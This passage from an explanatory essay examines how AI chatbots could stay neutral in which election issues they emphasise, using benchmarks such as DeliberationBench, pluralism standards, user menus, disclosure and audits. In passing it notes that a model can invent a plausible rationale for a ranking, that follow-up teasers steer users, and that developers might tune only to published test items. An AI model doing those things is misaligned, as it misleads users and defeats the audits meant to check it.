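Both chatbots' effects are perfectly correlated with those of deliberation, because the proposals come in the same order and the gaps between them are proportional. But chatbot B increases support for everything, including the fuel tax that people turned against when they deliberated. The average distance from the deliberative result helps distinguish the chatbots. It is 0.23 points for chatbot A and 0.40 for chatbot B.

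The benchmark also depends on poll organisers' choices. The researchers acknowledge that the experts who select the briefing materials cannot be completely neutral. The researchers left out immigration and several other subjects because the facts had changed since the last poll. They also advise against training models to match the benchmark, since a chatbot could reach the same opinions by very different means and might sometimes inform people better than deliberation does.

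A further problem for studying issue emphasis is that *DeliberationBench* measures opinions on proposals, and the organisers of a deliberative poll choose the topics in advance, so the results can't show which issues people would prioritise after deliberating. Organisers could instead ask citizens to deliberate about which problems matter most, with a most-important-problem question before and after. The German-speaking community in Belgium already has a permanent council of citizens that picks the topics for its citizens' assemblies. If similar deliberation in Marta's city led people to name the water supply more often, and a chatbot's users shifted the same way, that would be a good defence against the charge that the chatbot distorted their priorities.

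### Covering every reasonable view

Overton pluralism is a standard for the answer itself, which Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe as presenting the full spectrum of reasonable perspectives. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues introduced Overton pluralism in 2024 along with two alternatives. These are steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective when asked, and distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary in the same proportions as the views of a population.

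For Marta's election, a steerable chatbot would list the main issues as a tenant or a shopkeeper might see them, if she asked it to. A distributional chatbot would put housing first in 40 percent of its answers if 40 percent of residents named housing. Its emphasis would be representative across all users, but Marta would see only one answer, chosen by chance. A chatbot that followed Overton pluralism would give her every issue that a reasonable person might call important.

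This is the best of the three for someone who wants to know what she might be missing, but it helps more with choosing which issues to include than with deciding how much to emphasise each. If all 15 issues are reasonable candidates, a 200-word answer has about 13 words for each, enough to name an issue but hardly enough to explain why it matters. A longer answer has room for explanations, but then the chatbot can again say more about some issues than others. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan note that unequal framing is a known weakness of pluralistic answers. The tram answer Marta received earlier had arguments on both sides and still favoured one. Somebody also has to decide which perspectives are reasonable, and a problem that hardly anyone has noticed may be left out.

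### How close can a chatbot get?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* is a 2025 paper by Jillian Fisher, who led the budget experiment described earlier, and other researchers. The first half of the title is hard to dispute for issue emphasis, because no list can satisfy all five standards when they conflict, but some lists are still further from neutral than others.

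The table for Marta's city shows how an auditor could use this. Housing gets between 40 and 80 words under the four standards other than her personal priorities, so an answer with only 10 words on housing would give it too little room by all four. People could criticise that answer without agreeing on a standard. The water supply gets anywhere from 0 to 80 words, so almost any amount would be defensible. Checking answers against such ranges would therefore catch only large imbalances.

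Chatbots could also ask users what they care about before answering. An open question is better than a list, which would draw attention to whatever is on it, as it does in a survey. The chatbot could then spend 150 of its 200 words on Marta's stated priorities and the other 50 on issues she didn't mention that residents or experts consider serious. She would get a useful answer about her commute and still hear about the pipes. Many users would find the extra step annoying, particularly if they came to the chatbot because they didn't know what the issues were.

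Those users might prefer a menu, in which the chatbot names a dozen issues in one line each and lets them choose which to explore. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice website, does something similar with 38 policy statements and lets users give extra weight to the ones that matter most to them. Someone still has to choose the 38 statements, so a menu makes the selection broader and more visible but not neutral. Randomising the order for each user would at least stop the same issue from always benefiting from being listed first. Some US states rotate candidates' names on ballots for the same reason. But when one problem is much more urgent than the others, users lose useful information if the order is random, so the chatbot should tell them that the order doesn't indicate importance.

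Disclosure is easier than either approach and can be combined with both. A chatbot's answer can include a note that its list follows a particular survey, or that air pollution comes first because the user mentioned asthma earlier. The note is only useful if it is true. A model can produce a plausible explanation for a ranking that came from its training data, so developers would have to make the chatbot retrieve the survey first and build the list from it. Follow-up offers deserve the same care, since they influence what people ask next. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…" in one of its models, though it presented this as an improvement in tone.

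Outsiders can check whether an assistant's choice of emphasis is neutral only through audits. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users perceived a left-leaning slant in several popular models, and that a small change to the instructions made many of the models seem more neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Hall suggesting that companies measure such perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. Relying on users' judgement makes sense for tone, which readers can see, but it would work less well for issue emphasis, because someone who reads a list of four issues can't easily tell that a fifth is missing.

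A useful audit would publish its prompts, the date and version of each model, the list of issues, and the results against several baselines. Companies already have many of the tools for this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI could add open questions about elections in many countries. It should keep some of the questions secret, because developers might otherwise improve only the answers to the published ones. Independent researchers should also run audits, because a company that writes both the rules and the tests can leave out tests that might produce unwelcome results. In the EU, services designated under the Digital Services Act must already pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data on systemic risks.

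Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, four months after publishing its bias evaluation. Auditors would need to test the models voters are using and publish the results early enough for companies to fix problems before an election.
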